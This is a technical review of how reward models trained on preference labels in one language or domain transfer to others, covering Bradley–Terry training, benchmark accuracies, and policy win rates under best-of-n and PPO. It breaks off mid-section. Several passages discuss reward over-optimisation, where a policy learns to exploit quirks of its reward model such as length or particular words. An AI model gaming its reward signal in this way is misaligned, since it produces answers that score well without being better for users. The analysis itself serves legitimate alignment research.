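# Cross-lingual and cross-domain transfer of language-model reward models

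## How a reward model is built and how its transfer is measured

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give any answer a single score for how well it responds to its prompt. Developers fine-tune it on preference data, which consists of prompts with answers that a person or an AI has rated or ranked. They use the scores to choose among another language model's answers, or to train that model to write better ones. Preference data is expensive to collect because, in principle, somebody has to judge answers separately in every language. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether a reward model trained on judgements in one language could improve a model's answers in another.

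Reward models often transfer between languages and between subjects, but the reason is much less clear. An English-trained reward model may score Korean answers sensibly because the underlying pretrained model already represented what makes an answer good, so the labels (the ratings in the preference data) added little. Or it may have learned something from the labels that also holds in Korean. The difference matters to anyone hoping to shape a model's behaviour by choosing its labels.

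### From comparisons to scores

Preference data usually consists of comparisons between replies. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and, at every turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons, plus 42,000 from workers trying to provoke harmful replies. The labels were noisy: researchers at Anthropic, the company that ran the study, agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Datasets have since grown several hundredfold. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, in which people oversee quality and language models judge pairs at scale under human guidance. Some datasets instead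 rate each answer as good or bad, and a reward model can be trained on those as an ordinary classifier.

The base model is the language model from which a reward model starts, usually one with instruction tuning on top of its pretraining. At its last step a language model turns a vector of internal activations, its representation of the text so far, into one number for every token in its vocabulary. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, describe the conversion. The developer removes that output layer and puts a single vector w in its place, of the same length as the representation. The score of answer y to prompt x is then a dot product:

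r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the final-layer representation at the last token of the answer, so anything that affects the score must be present in that vector. Fine-tuning adjusts w and usually the layers below it. In a model with eight billion parameters, w adds a few thousand. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that reward models start from a large language model because it already has the understanding of meaning that the job requires.

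Since the data holds choices and the model produces scores, training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ to be

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of

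−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

with y⁺ the answer the labeller preferred and y⁻ the other one.

Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model's predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and the next training step widens the gap a little. If the labeller chose the second answer, the loss is about 1.17, and the step narrows the gap. The push on the gap is a little more than twice as strong in the second case, because the slope of the loss is 0.69 in magnitude rather than 0.31.

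The predicted probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same result as 1.2 and 0.4. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding an amount to the scores doesn't change the fit if that amount depends only on the prompt. A reward model could therefore score every Korean answer ten points below every English one and still rank the Korean answers perfectly, so a lower average score in Korean doesn't show that transfer failed.

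Bai and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities implied by score gaps matched the share of pairs the model ranked correctly. The match was very close for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. A model trained on both the helpful and harmless data was slightly under-confident, and accuracy fell on pairs where both answers scored high. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. If a model has seen only English labels, a score gap of 0.8 between two Korean answers may not mean a 69% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

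### Two yardsticks

The source is the language or domain of the labels that trained the reward model, and the target is the one where the model is used. Transfer is zero-shot when training included no target labels. A natural baseline is a same-language reward model, trained on labels in the target language. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and fine-tuned a copy of the same 3-billion-parameter base model on each version. The judgements are the same in every version, so any difference between the English-trained and Korean-trained models on Korean test pairs must come from the language of the training text and any translation errors. Those errors put the Korean-trained model at a disadvantage,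 which makes it a somewhat weak baseline.

Pairwise accuracy, the easier of the two measures to compute, is the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and a rule as crude as choosing the longer answer can do better. The highest achievable accuracy is also below 100% because people disagree about which answer is better. If two people agree on only 63% of pairs, a reward model that matches one person's choices 65% of the time may have little room to improve.

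Developers ultimately want the reward model's scores to improve the policy, the model that writes the answers. To test this, a judge (a person or a strong language model) compares the optimised policy's answers with those of a stated comparison model, usually the same policy before optimisation. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the optimised policy's answers, and a win rate of 50% against the unoptimised policy means that optimisation brought no improvement.

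Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, and it does not change the policy's weights. The policy samples n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the output. The distribution of these outputs stays close to the policy's own. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for sixteen samples.

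In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales. If the two earlier answers, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, are equally likely at the start, the first ends up 2.2 times as likely as the second when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it ends up about 3,000 times as likely, so a small error in the scores can strongly affect which answers the policy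 writes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts that formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward r(x, y) equals β times the log of the ratio between that policy's probability for the answer and the starting policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so one can train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model can still supply the pairs. Hong and colleagues sampled four answers to each translated prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected answers for DPO.

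A reward model's accuracy in a target language is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that it will be useful there. For each target language in a summarisation task, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by how accurately their reward models judged the target's data, and again by the win rates of the policies trained with those reward models. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.1. Part of the reason may be that the accuracies were close together, near the level at which human raters agree with one another. Optimisation also pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the test pairs, including some that the reward model overrates (reward over-optimisation).

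### What English labels leave open

A reward model can judge text only in languages that its base model learned in pretraining. Older work on classifiers suggests that, given such pretraining, much of what a model learns from labelled examples in one language transfers to others. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, took a model that Google had pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages and fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in Urdu. It then labelled Hindi, which has a different script, with 91% accuracy, without having seen any labelled Hindi. At finding names in text, a version pretrained only on English scored close to zero when the training and test languages used different scripts, while the multilingual model scored between 40% and 70% even when the two languages shared almost no vocabulary. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*,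 fine-tuned the same multilingual model on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its accuracy averaged 66.3% over fifteen languages, where guessing gives 33%, compared with 71.6% when the training data was machine-translated into each language. Accuracy on Swahili was only 50.4%. Transfer in newer models is also useful but uneven. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.611 when the training and test languages matched and 0.525 when they differed. Training on Japanese and testing on Chinese gave 0.642, while the reverse gave 0.451.

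People agree less about the quality of a reply than about a word's part of speech. Wu and colleagues state the extra assumption that reward models need, which is that a good English answer is still good after translation into Spanish. They consider this a weak assumption, and for summaries it surely is, but they expect it to fail on culture-specific questions.

English labels alone cannot determine how a reward model scores Korean answers. For example, given a reward model r trained on English labels, we can define a second scoring function, r′, that returns r for any English answer and −r for any Korean one. The two have the same loss and accuracy on English pairs, so no quantity of English labels could favour one over the other. They disagree on every Korean pair, so if r ranks 72% of them correctly, r′ ranks 28% correctly. More generally, any set of Korean scores can be combined with the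 same English scores, and every resulting function fits the English data equally well.

Labels on one set of English pairs do not logically determine a reward model's scores on new English pairs or on Korean pairs. But the new English pairs come from the same population as the labeled ones, so sampling theory gives good grounds to expect accuracy on a random sample to carry over to the rest. Korean pairs come from a different population, so sampling theory gives no such guarantee for them.

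r′ is contrived, and gradient descent from a multilingual base model would almost certainly never arrive at it. The example is useful because it shows that something other than the English labels makes r the likelier outcome, since r′ fits those labels just as well. The cause must be the base model, which may represent English and Korean answers in similar ways; the training procedure, which starts from that model and changes it only to a limited extent; or some regularity common to both sets of data, such as better answers tending to be longer.

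There is direct evidence that pretraining determines some of the reward-model behaviour that the labels leave open. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that language models differing only in random seed could rely on substantially different shortcuts. In a similar experiment on reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 performed almost equally well on held-out pairs. For the 3-billion-parameter models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best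 of sixteen sampled answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, since sixteen samples will include near-ties. Stronger evidence for the effect of pretraining is that reward models from the same run rated each other's choices markedly higher than reward models from different runs did. The experiment tested a move from the labelled answers to a policy's own, without a change of language, so it bears on cross-lingual transfer by analogy.

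### Three explanations for transfer

The base model may already have a representation of answer quality that applies in every language it has learned, since predicting text by writers of varying competence plausibly requires representing competence. If so, the labels only have to select that representation, so a modest number should be enough and their language should hardly matter.

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gave an early version of this idea, applied to human values in general rather than reward models. A system trained only to predict its data might form a simple internal representation of human values, and a second stage of training on human feedback could then score well by using that representation directly. Wentworth noted that the labels must be good enough to pick out the concept, but noisy enough that the learner gains nothing by modelling the labelling process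 itself, mistakes included. Wentworth put the chance that such a representation forms at about 70%, the chance that training then uses it at 10–20%, and the chance of the whole path at roughly 10%. These are one person's guesses, made before anyone had run the cross-lingual experiments, but the concern about labels that are too informative still applies.

The labels may instead teach a new rule that the base model never connected with quality, based on features that do not depend on language. Suppose the labellers preferred answers that end with a question. A multilingual model can probably represent this feature similarly in English and Korean, so the rule would transfer whether or not it is related to quality. If transfer works this way, arbitrary labels, or labels that favour worse answers, should transfer about as well as sensible ones.

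At worst, transfer may come from a surface cue, such as length or formatting, that correlates with preference in both data sets but isn't what people value. A reward model that had learned only to prefer longer answers could reach respectable accuracy in five languages. It would fail on pairs where the shorter answer is better, and a policy optimised against it would just write longer answers.

All of these could be partly true of the same reward model. A surface cue is the easiest to detect, using test pairs in which length or formatting favors the worse answer. It is harder to tell whether the labels selected a notion of quality the base model already had or taught it a new rule, since both explanations predict good accuracy in the target language and both require representations that the languages share. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to vary the pretraining while holding the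 labels fixed, or use labels that contradict the ordinary sense of a good answer.

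## Judging answers in a language the labels did not cover

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on their 86,000 English pairs and on each of the four machine translations, starting from two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They did the same with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

Hong and colleagues used RewardBench, a public set of English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Its four categories are chat, hard chat (where the answers differ more subtly), safety, and reasoning, which includes mathematics and programming. They translated the whole test into each target language and took the unweighted mean of the four category accuracies. The table gives that mean for the English-trained reward model first and the same-language one second.

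| Test language | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.3 / 75.0 | 78.1 / 75.5 | 80.1 / 81.0 |
| Italian | 79.0 / 73.0 | 79.0 / 75.8 | 80.0 / 79.1 |
| Korean | 71.6 / 67.3 | 72.8 / 68.5 | 73.3 / 72.7 |
| Chinese | 70.2 / 65.6 | 72.2 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 69.6 |

The English-trained model scored 2.6 to 6.0 points higher in all eight comparisons at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the difference ranged only from −0.9 to +1.1 points.

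Training in the target language had no visible benefit even over training on data translated into other languages. The Chinese-trained model was the worst of the five Llama reward models at judging Chinese, and the Korean-trained model was the worst of the five Qwen 3B models at judging Korean. With Qwen 7B, the Spanish-trained model judged Chinese best, at 73.2%, and all five models scored within a point of each other on Korean. If the models had mainly learned a language-specific idea of a good answer from the labels, the one trained in the target language should at least have scored near the top.

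Although the English-trained Llama model beat the same-language models, it was much less accurate in other languages than in English. It scored 90.0% on the original English test, about 79% on the Spanish and Italian versions, and 70–72% on the Korean and Chinese ones. These drops of 11 to 20 points are several times its lead over the same-language models, though some of the loss may come from errors in the translated test.

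### Opposite movements inside one average

The Chinese result for Llama shows how little the mean can reveal.

| Category (Chinese test, Llama 3B) | Chinese-trained | English-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.7 | 54.7 | −14.0 |
| Hard chat | 59.9 | 64.0 | +4.1 |
| Safety | 81.2 | 82.6 | +1.4 |
| Reasoning | 52.6 | 79.3 | +26.7 |
| Mean | 65.6 | 70.2 | +4.6 |

The English-trained model's average lead of 4.6 points, shown in the bottom row, comes entirely from reasoning, where it leads by about 27 points. In the other three categories it trails by an average of 2.8 points. On ordinary chat, probably the category closest to what most people use an assistant for, it picks the better answer 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

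The pattern is the same for Qwen. The English-trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 58.7% and 55.0% on Chinese chat, respectively. Across all three base models, the twelve reward models trained on translated data scored between 61.2% and 73.5% there, including those trained on Spanish, Italian and Korean. So the English-trained models have a specific problem with Chinese chat that almost any translated training data reduces. One possible reason is that translated training text resembles the translated test text, whatever the language, but we can't tell from this experiment.

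With every base model, the Chinese-trained reward model was the worst of the five on Chinese reasoning. The Chinese-trained Llama model scored 52.6% on the Chinese translations of the reasoning questions but 86.6% on the English originals. Translation can't have destroyed the difference between good and bad answers, because the English-trained model still picked the better answer on 79.3% of the translated questions.

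RewardBench's reasoning questions also have a known flaw. In the mathematics pairs, the preferred answer puts its result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after a heading (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). A reward model that had learned to score boxed answers higher could do well on these pairs in any language, provided the translation kept the box. It is unknown how much of the English advantage on reasoning comes from this cue.

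Leaving reasoning out of the mean is a reasonable check on the main result. Without reasoning, the English-trained 3B models still lead in Spanish, Italian and Korean, by 1.4 to 4.9 points, but trail in Chinese with both base models. They therefore lead in six of the eight comparisons, though by less than when reasoning is included.

### Original text against translated text

A bigger problem with using these numbers to compare languages is that only the English training set is original text. English labels may work better than Korean labels just because clean text works better than translated text.

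The labels are a further source of error. More than half of the pairs from which Hong and colleagues drew their training set (60,000 of 108,000) have no human judgement. For those pairs, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored the English answers. If a translator mangles the code in the better of two answers, the Korean pair keeps a label that no longer fits it. One would expect this damage to be worst for programming and mathematics, and the same-language models did worst on reasoning. This pattern suggests translation damage, but a base model that is weak in Korean or Chinese would produce a similar one.

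Same-language reward models built on the larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly caught up, even though they were trained on the same translated data, errors included. So translation errors alone can't determine the size of the gap. Either a larger base model is less affected by noisy labels, or the smaller ones had a separate difficulty learning from non-English text. Hong and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, in which non-English training disturbs the base model's representations more than English training does.

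Other work supports the idea that translating training data hurts performance. *M-Prometheus* (2025) describes multilingual judges, language models that write feedback on an answer before grading it. Its developers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write training examples directly in each of five non-English languages, and they report that training on translated feedback "yielded poor results". Wu and colleagues compared using a reward model directly across languages with translating its training data into the target language first. Direct use gave slightly better policies, with an average win rate of 58.8% against 57.5%. This small difference suggests that translation does some harm but not severe harm, at least for summaries, which contain little code.

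### Accuracy on ratings people gave in their own languages

Wu and colleagues' own accuracy tests avoid the translation problem because raters judged the answers in the original language. The summarisation data comes from Seahorse, in which human raters marked summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese as good or bad. It has about 7,700 to 14,000 training examples per language. The dialogue data comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project whose contributors ranked chat replies. Only English, Spanish and Russian had enough data to use, and Russian had just 2,627 training pairs and 135 test pairs, so the sampling error on its accuracy is about eight percentage points either way.

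They trained one reward model per language, applied each to every other language's test data, and compared the results with two crude baselines:

- **Majority.** For summaries, give every one the commoner of the two ratings. For dialogue, the baseline is guessing.
- **Length.** For dialogue, always choose the longer reply, or always the shorter, whichever did better on the training data. For summaries, call everything on one side of a length threshold good, with the threshold also set on the training data.

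The reward models often beat the majority baseline and guessing in languages they had no labels for, but by modest margins. The Vietnamese summarisation model was about level with the majority baseline even on Vietnamese. Some dialogue models did worse than the length rule, which judges replies by counting characters.

That raises the possibility that the models had learned length and little else. Wu and colleagues checked how often the reward models and the length rule gave the same verdict, and found 72.6% agreement. To interpret that, one needs the agreement to expect from two judges whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

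pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two independent judges who are each right 68% of the time would agree on about 56% of cases (both right in 46%, both wrong in 10%). Wu and colleagues calculate 56.6% from the actual accuracies. The observed agreement is sixteen points higher, so the models and the length rule have something in common.

It isn't clear that the models agree because of length. The formula assumes their mistakes are independent, which won't be true on this kind of data. Where a rater made an odd choice, two good judges would both disagree with the label and so agree with each other. Longer replies may also be better on average, in which case a model that judged quality perfectly would often pick the longer one. Length seems to explain part of what these reward models do, but more than a quarter of their verdicts favor the shorter reply.

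Wu and colleagues attribute the modest accuracies partly to the subjectivity of the task. Two people rating the same Seahorse summaries agree 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish, and the reward models' accuracies are near those levels. A model could still score higher than the human agreement rate. If each rater independently matches the consensus view with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals the English rate of 0.63 when p is about 0.755. A model that always gave the consensus answer would then match a single rater about 75% of the time. So a reward model with accuracy in the mid-sixties is about as good as one more human rater, and under these simple assumptions it could still gain about ten points.

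They also tried a test that needs no human ratings. They took answers from a policy optimised in the target language, treated them as better than the unoptimised policy's answers, and found that a reward model from another language mostly scored them higher. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a target-language reward model had selected the optimised answers. If both reward models give long answers higher scores, the test comes out positive whether or not the answers improved.

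The native ratings also differ across languages in ways that Hong and colleagues' translated sets did not. Each Seahorse language has its own raters and its own mix of source documents. For instance, the English data includes short news summaries, while other languages rely more on how-to articles. Models trained on the German and Turkish ratings therefore differ in more than the language of their labels.

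### Larger native datasets

Much more untranslated preference data has become available since 2025. *mR3* (2025), a project on multilingual judges, draws on 140,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. The votes cover 126 languages, though 52% are in English. Native labels helped in some experiments but not in others, and the difference seems to depend on what each dataset and test contain.

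*Cheems* (2025) introduces a Chinese benchmark and uses it to compare reward models trained on a range of Chinese and English preference datasets, all with the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The best English datasets came out ahead of the best Chinese ones. The paper describes a "critical gap" between the two groups and concludes that Chinese needs better preference data. This suggests that the quality of the labels can matter more than whether they are in the right language. It also makes it seem less likely that Hong and colleagues' result is due to machine translation alone.

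*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges separately on English, Spanish or Basque and tested them on all three. Training in the test language worked best, but training in a different language still consistently beat no training. Most of the transfer was from languages with plenty of text to languages with less.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data allows a test of transfer in the reverse direction, from other languages into English. Wang and colleagues collected 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages from annotators fluent in each language, and about 30% of the comparisons were in Chinese. They also collected about 32,400 English comparisons on general, scientific and programming questions. They trained one reward model on each set, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested both on two English benchmarks.

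The multilingual model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, against 79.9% for the English-trained model, despite having a quarter of the data and no English labels. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, it scored 69.4% against 73.7%. The English set included labels from science and programming specialists. When Wang and colleagues trained on only the general English questions, the JudgeBench score fell to 69.7%, so the labels' subject matter probably explains most of the gap on that benchmark.

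The RM-Bench result comes from how the two models respond to style. In the benchmark's easy pairs, the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted, and in the hard pairs, the worse answer is. The English-trained model did better than the multilingual one on easy pairs (92.1% against 86.5%) and much worse on hard ones (71.1% against 80.0%). When both answers were concise, the two models were equally accurate, at just under 85%. When the worse answer was padded, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English-trained model and 78.3% for the multilingual one.

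Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Annotators' preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones in the three English subsets, but less than 4% longer in the multilingual subset. Training a Llama model against the English reward model made its answers 3.4 times as long on one set of test prompts, while training against the multilingual one barely changed their length.

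So the multilingual model's advantage on RM-Bench is weak evidence about the effect of language. The model learned less of a surface cue because that cue was weaker in its training labels, due to either the annotators or the answers they happened to see. Hong and colleagues' design avoids this particular problem, since translating the same pairs roughly preserves which answer is longer.

### Qualities that are local

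The experiments so far mostly concern qualities we would expect to be the same everywhere, such as whether a summary is accurate or a proof is right. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta (2025) set out to measure qualities that can vary by language or region. They wrote prompt templates in English and had native speakers translate them and fill in local details for 47 language varieties, counting Mexican and European Spanish, for example, as two. Native speakers from each region then rated a total of 6,423 pairs of answers, each for one of four qualities: fluency, tone, localised tone (local expressions and cultural fit) and localised factuality (being right about the local context).

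They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these ratings, once with all the languages and once with only the English data. The resulting judge writes out its reasoning and then grades both answers, so it is similar to the reward models above but not the same. The scores below are the share of test pairs on which the grades give the correct outcome (win, loss or tie), so guessing would score about a third.

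| Quality | Untrained | English labels only | Labels in all 47 varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 55.9 | 55.3 | 61.9 |
| Tone | 66.8 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Localised tone | 60.5 | 57.4 | 67.6 |
| Localised factuality | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.9 |
| All pairs | 57.1 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

Training on English labels did not improve the judge overall. It scored 57.1% untrained and 56.5% after training, a drop well within sampling error on 1,766 test pairs and so not good evidence of harm. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough to generalise across the 47 varieties.

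The two training runs also differed in the number of examples. Only four of the 47 varieties are English, and each variety contributes about the same number of examples, so the English-only judge learned from roughly 380 pairs and the other from about 4,400. A judge trained on 380 Korean pairs might have done no better than the English-only one. There is no comparison using equal numbers of pairs from English and from a mixture of languages to separate the effect of language from that of training-set size.

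The differences between qualities are harder to explain by data volume alone. With English labels, the judge did as well on tone (whether an answer is helpful, engaging and fair) as it did with labels in all 47 varieties, but it was ten points behind on localised tone and more than six behind on fluency. Each row is based on only a few hundred pairs, so the small differences on tone could easily be noise, but the ten-point gap probably isn't. That gap also fits Wu and colleagues' expectation that transfer would weaken on answers whose quality depends on the reader's culture. The judge got worse at localised factuality, the one quality that depends on knowing local facts, even with labels from every variety. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judging it requires search or other tools, which preference data can't provide.

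## Training a model in one language with a reward model from another

Wu and colleagues also optimised policies in one language against reward models from another, and had three kinds of judge decide whether the answers had improved.

### The set-up

To get starting policies for summarization, they fine-tuned mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters, separately in each of the six Seahorse languages on documents paired with reference summaries. They then trained a reward model for each language on that language's ratings. They did the same for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, using the OpenAssistant data and PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. A German-to-Spanish experiment therefore uses Spanish documents and summaries, German ratings, and no Spanish ratings.

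They optimised each policy in two ways. With best-of-n, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the policy and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which limits the KL divergence from the starting policy to about 3.2. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small, they trained the summarisation policies for 3,000 steps with β set to 0.1. PPO made little difference on dialogue, as the developers of OpenAssistant had also found, so the dialogue results below come from best-of-n.

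Each win rate compares the optimised policy with the starting policy in the same target language. The judges were the target-language reward model, two large language models (GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L) prompted to pick the better answer, and people who described themselves as native or advanced speakers. The human judges judged answers only in English and Spanish, making 250 comparisons per language pair for PPO and 100 for best-of-n.

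The language-model judges seem about as reliable as an additional human judge. On summaries, PaLM-2-L agreed with the human judges 65% of the time in English and 66% in Spanish, and GPT-4 agreed with them 69% and 62% of the time. Two human judges agreed with each other 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish.

### What people preferred

The table gives the human win rates for summarisation policies trained with PPO.

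| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
| German | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| English | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 66.2 | 64.7 |

With 250 comparisons per policy, the margin of error is about six points either way, so all twelve policies improved on their starting points. A reward model from another language also beat the same-language one in eight of ten cases. This is limited evidence of an advantage, because the largest lead was under five points and the five cases for each target language share one same-language result. If the English-on-English policy scored low by chance in its 250 comparisons, every other reward model would look better relative to it.

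With best-of-n, human-judged win rates ranged from 52% to 63% for English summaries and from 61% to 69% for Spanish ones, depending on the reward model. With 100 comparisons, the lowest English win rates are too close to 50% to count as improvements.

The main result, that people preferred the aligned model in more than 70% of cases, comes from a single dialogue experiment. Aligning an English model with a Spanish reward model gave a win rate of 71.4%, compared with 67.6% for an English reward model. Most developers would need to go the other way, from English labels to Spanish answers. When people judged Spanish dialogue, the English reward model gave a win rate of 52.0%, which is no evidence of improvement, and the Spanish one gave 56.4%. Language-model judges reported higher win rates for the English reward model on Spanish dialogue. The rate was 58.0% with GPT-4 and 65.0% with PaLM-2-L,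 which is outside the margin of error of the human figure.

### The same-language reward model had no general advantage

People judged only some of the language pairs, but the two language models judged all of them. The table shows win rates for best-of-n summaries, as judged by PaLM-2-L.

| Target language | Same-language reward model | English reward model | Worst reward model from another language |
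|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 56.4 | 46.5 (Vietnamese) |
| English | 55.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 (Russian) |
| Spanish | 62.4 | 66.1 | 59.2 (Russian) |
| Russian | 63.6 | 70.7 | 65.6 (Vietnamese) |
| Turkish | 60.4 | 67.2 | 59.0 (Russian) |
| Vietnamese | 58.0 | 63.1 | 56.3 (Russian) |

The average win rate is about the same whether the reward model and the policy use different languages (58.8% over 30 pairs) or the same one (58.7% over six). For Russian summaries, all five reward models from other languages did better than the Russian one, but for English summaries, none did better than the English one. In four cases the policy ended up worse than it started, with win rates between 46.5% and 48.2%. All four applied a Russian or Vietnamese reward model to German or English.

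These results depend on having good example summaries in the target language. When Wu and colleagues replaced the Turkish examples with English ones machine-translated into Turkish, the win rate with the English reward model and best-of-n fell from 67.2% to 47.1%. The main cause seems to be that the English collections contain different kinds of document and a different style of summary. Translation errors mattered less, since Turkish examples translated into English and back still gave 61.7%. With PPO, which depends less on the starting policy, the Turkish win rate was higher with translated examples (59.6%) than with originals (54.8%), but the German policy's win rate collapsed to 28.8%.

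### Direct use against translated labels

Using a reward model directly did slightly better on average than translating its training data first (58.8% against 57.5%), but the difference varied widely by source language. With English labels, direct use averaged 64.7% and translation 58.7%, which accounts for about three-quarters of the total advantage over all 30 pairs. With Russian labels, translation did better, averaging 56.0% against 53.8% for direct use.

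Translating English labels looks like a waste of effort in the case that matters most in practice, at least for summaries and with the machine translation of the time (Google Translate). It also requires training a separate reward model for each target language instead of one for all of them.

### Can a policy exploit quirks learned in another language?

Surprisingly, a reward model trained without Russian labels can improve Russian summaries more than one trained on Russian ratings. Wu and colleagues suggest that the language mismatch protects against over-optimisation. Suppose the Russian ratings favour summaries that contain certain Russian words. A Russian reward model would learn to over-reward those words, and a Russian policy optimised against it would learn to use them. An English reward model may over-reward certain English words, but a Russian policy almost never writes those words,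 so it gains little from them and is rewarded mainly for qualities that apply to both languages.

They offer three pieces of evidence, and none is strong.

The first is that reward models from other languages beat the same-language one much less often when the target-language reward model is the judge. This would happen if that judge shared the quirks, but it would happen with best-of-n anyway. The same-language reward model picks whichever of the 64 answers it scores highest, so no other reward model can choose an answer that the judge scores higher.

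They also cite the weaker results with translated labels as evidence. The translated and original labels contain the same judgements, but only the translated ones could teach a reward model quirks about target-language words. They acknowledge that translation errors would produce the same gap. The gap was also reversed for the Russian labels.

The most direct test was to run each of the six summarisation reward models on summaries in every language and fit a linear model that predicts the score from word counts alone. The linear model's R², the share of the variation in scores it can predict, was 0.65 when the reward model judged its own language and 0.63 when it judged another. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is tiny and comes without any estimate of uncertainty. Noise could also explain it, since a reward model is probably noisier in a language it has no labels for,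 and noise lowers R² whether or not the model has quirks to exploit. A high R² doesn't by itself indicate a flaw either, because good and bad summaries of the same article use different words.

They also plotted win rates against the KL divergence between the PPO-trained policies and their starting points, saw no clear relationship, and concluded that they had not observed over-optimisation. This fits badly with the explanation that policies lose quality by exploiting same-language reward models, since one would expect some sign of that in the plot. A sharper test would increase the optimisation pressure step by step and check whether the gap between same-language and other-language reward models grows.

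A simpler explanation for many of the cases may be that some reward models are better than others. The English summarisation data had 14,031 rated examples, and no other language had more than 8,741. In dialogue, English had 22,076 training pairs and Russian 2,627. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model had a win rate of 59.6% on Russian dialogue, against 52.5% for the Russian one. A difference in quality would also explain why no other reward model beat the English one on English summaries, which the mismatch account doesn't predict. But it doesn't explain why four reward models with far less data came out ahead of the English one when people judged the PPO-trained English summaries, although those margins could be chance.

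### Choosing a source language

Wu and colleagues recommend English as the default source, and their best-of-n results support that. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model had the highest win rate for all six target languages. After PPO, however, GPT-4 gave the Vietnamese reward model the highest win rate for five of the six, and people also gave it the highest win rate on English summaries. This reward model was only slightly more accurate on Vietnamese ratings than always guessing the more common rating (71.3% against 67.9%), and PaLM-2-L judged that using it for best-of-n made German and English summaries worse. So advice about source languages may not carry over from one optimisation method to another.

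They then looked for something that would predict which source languages work:

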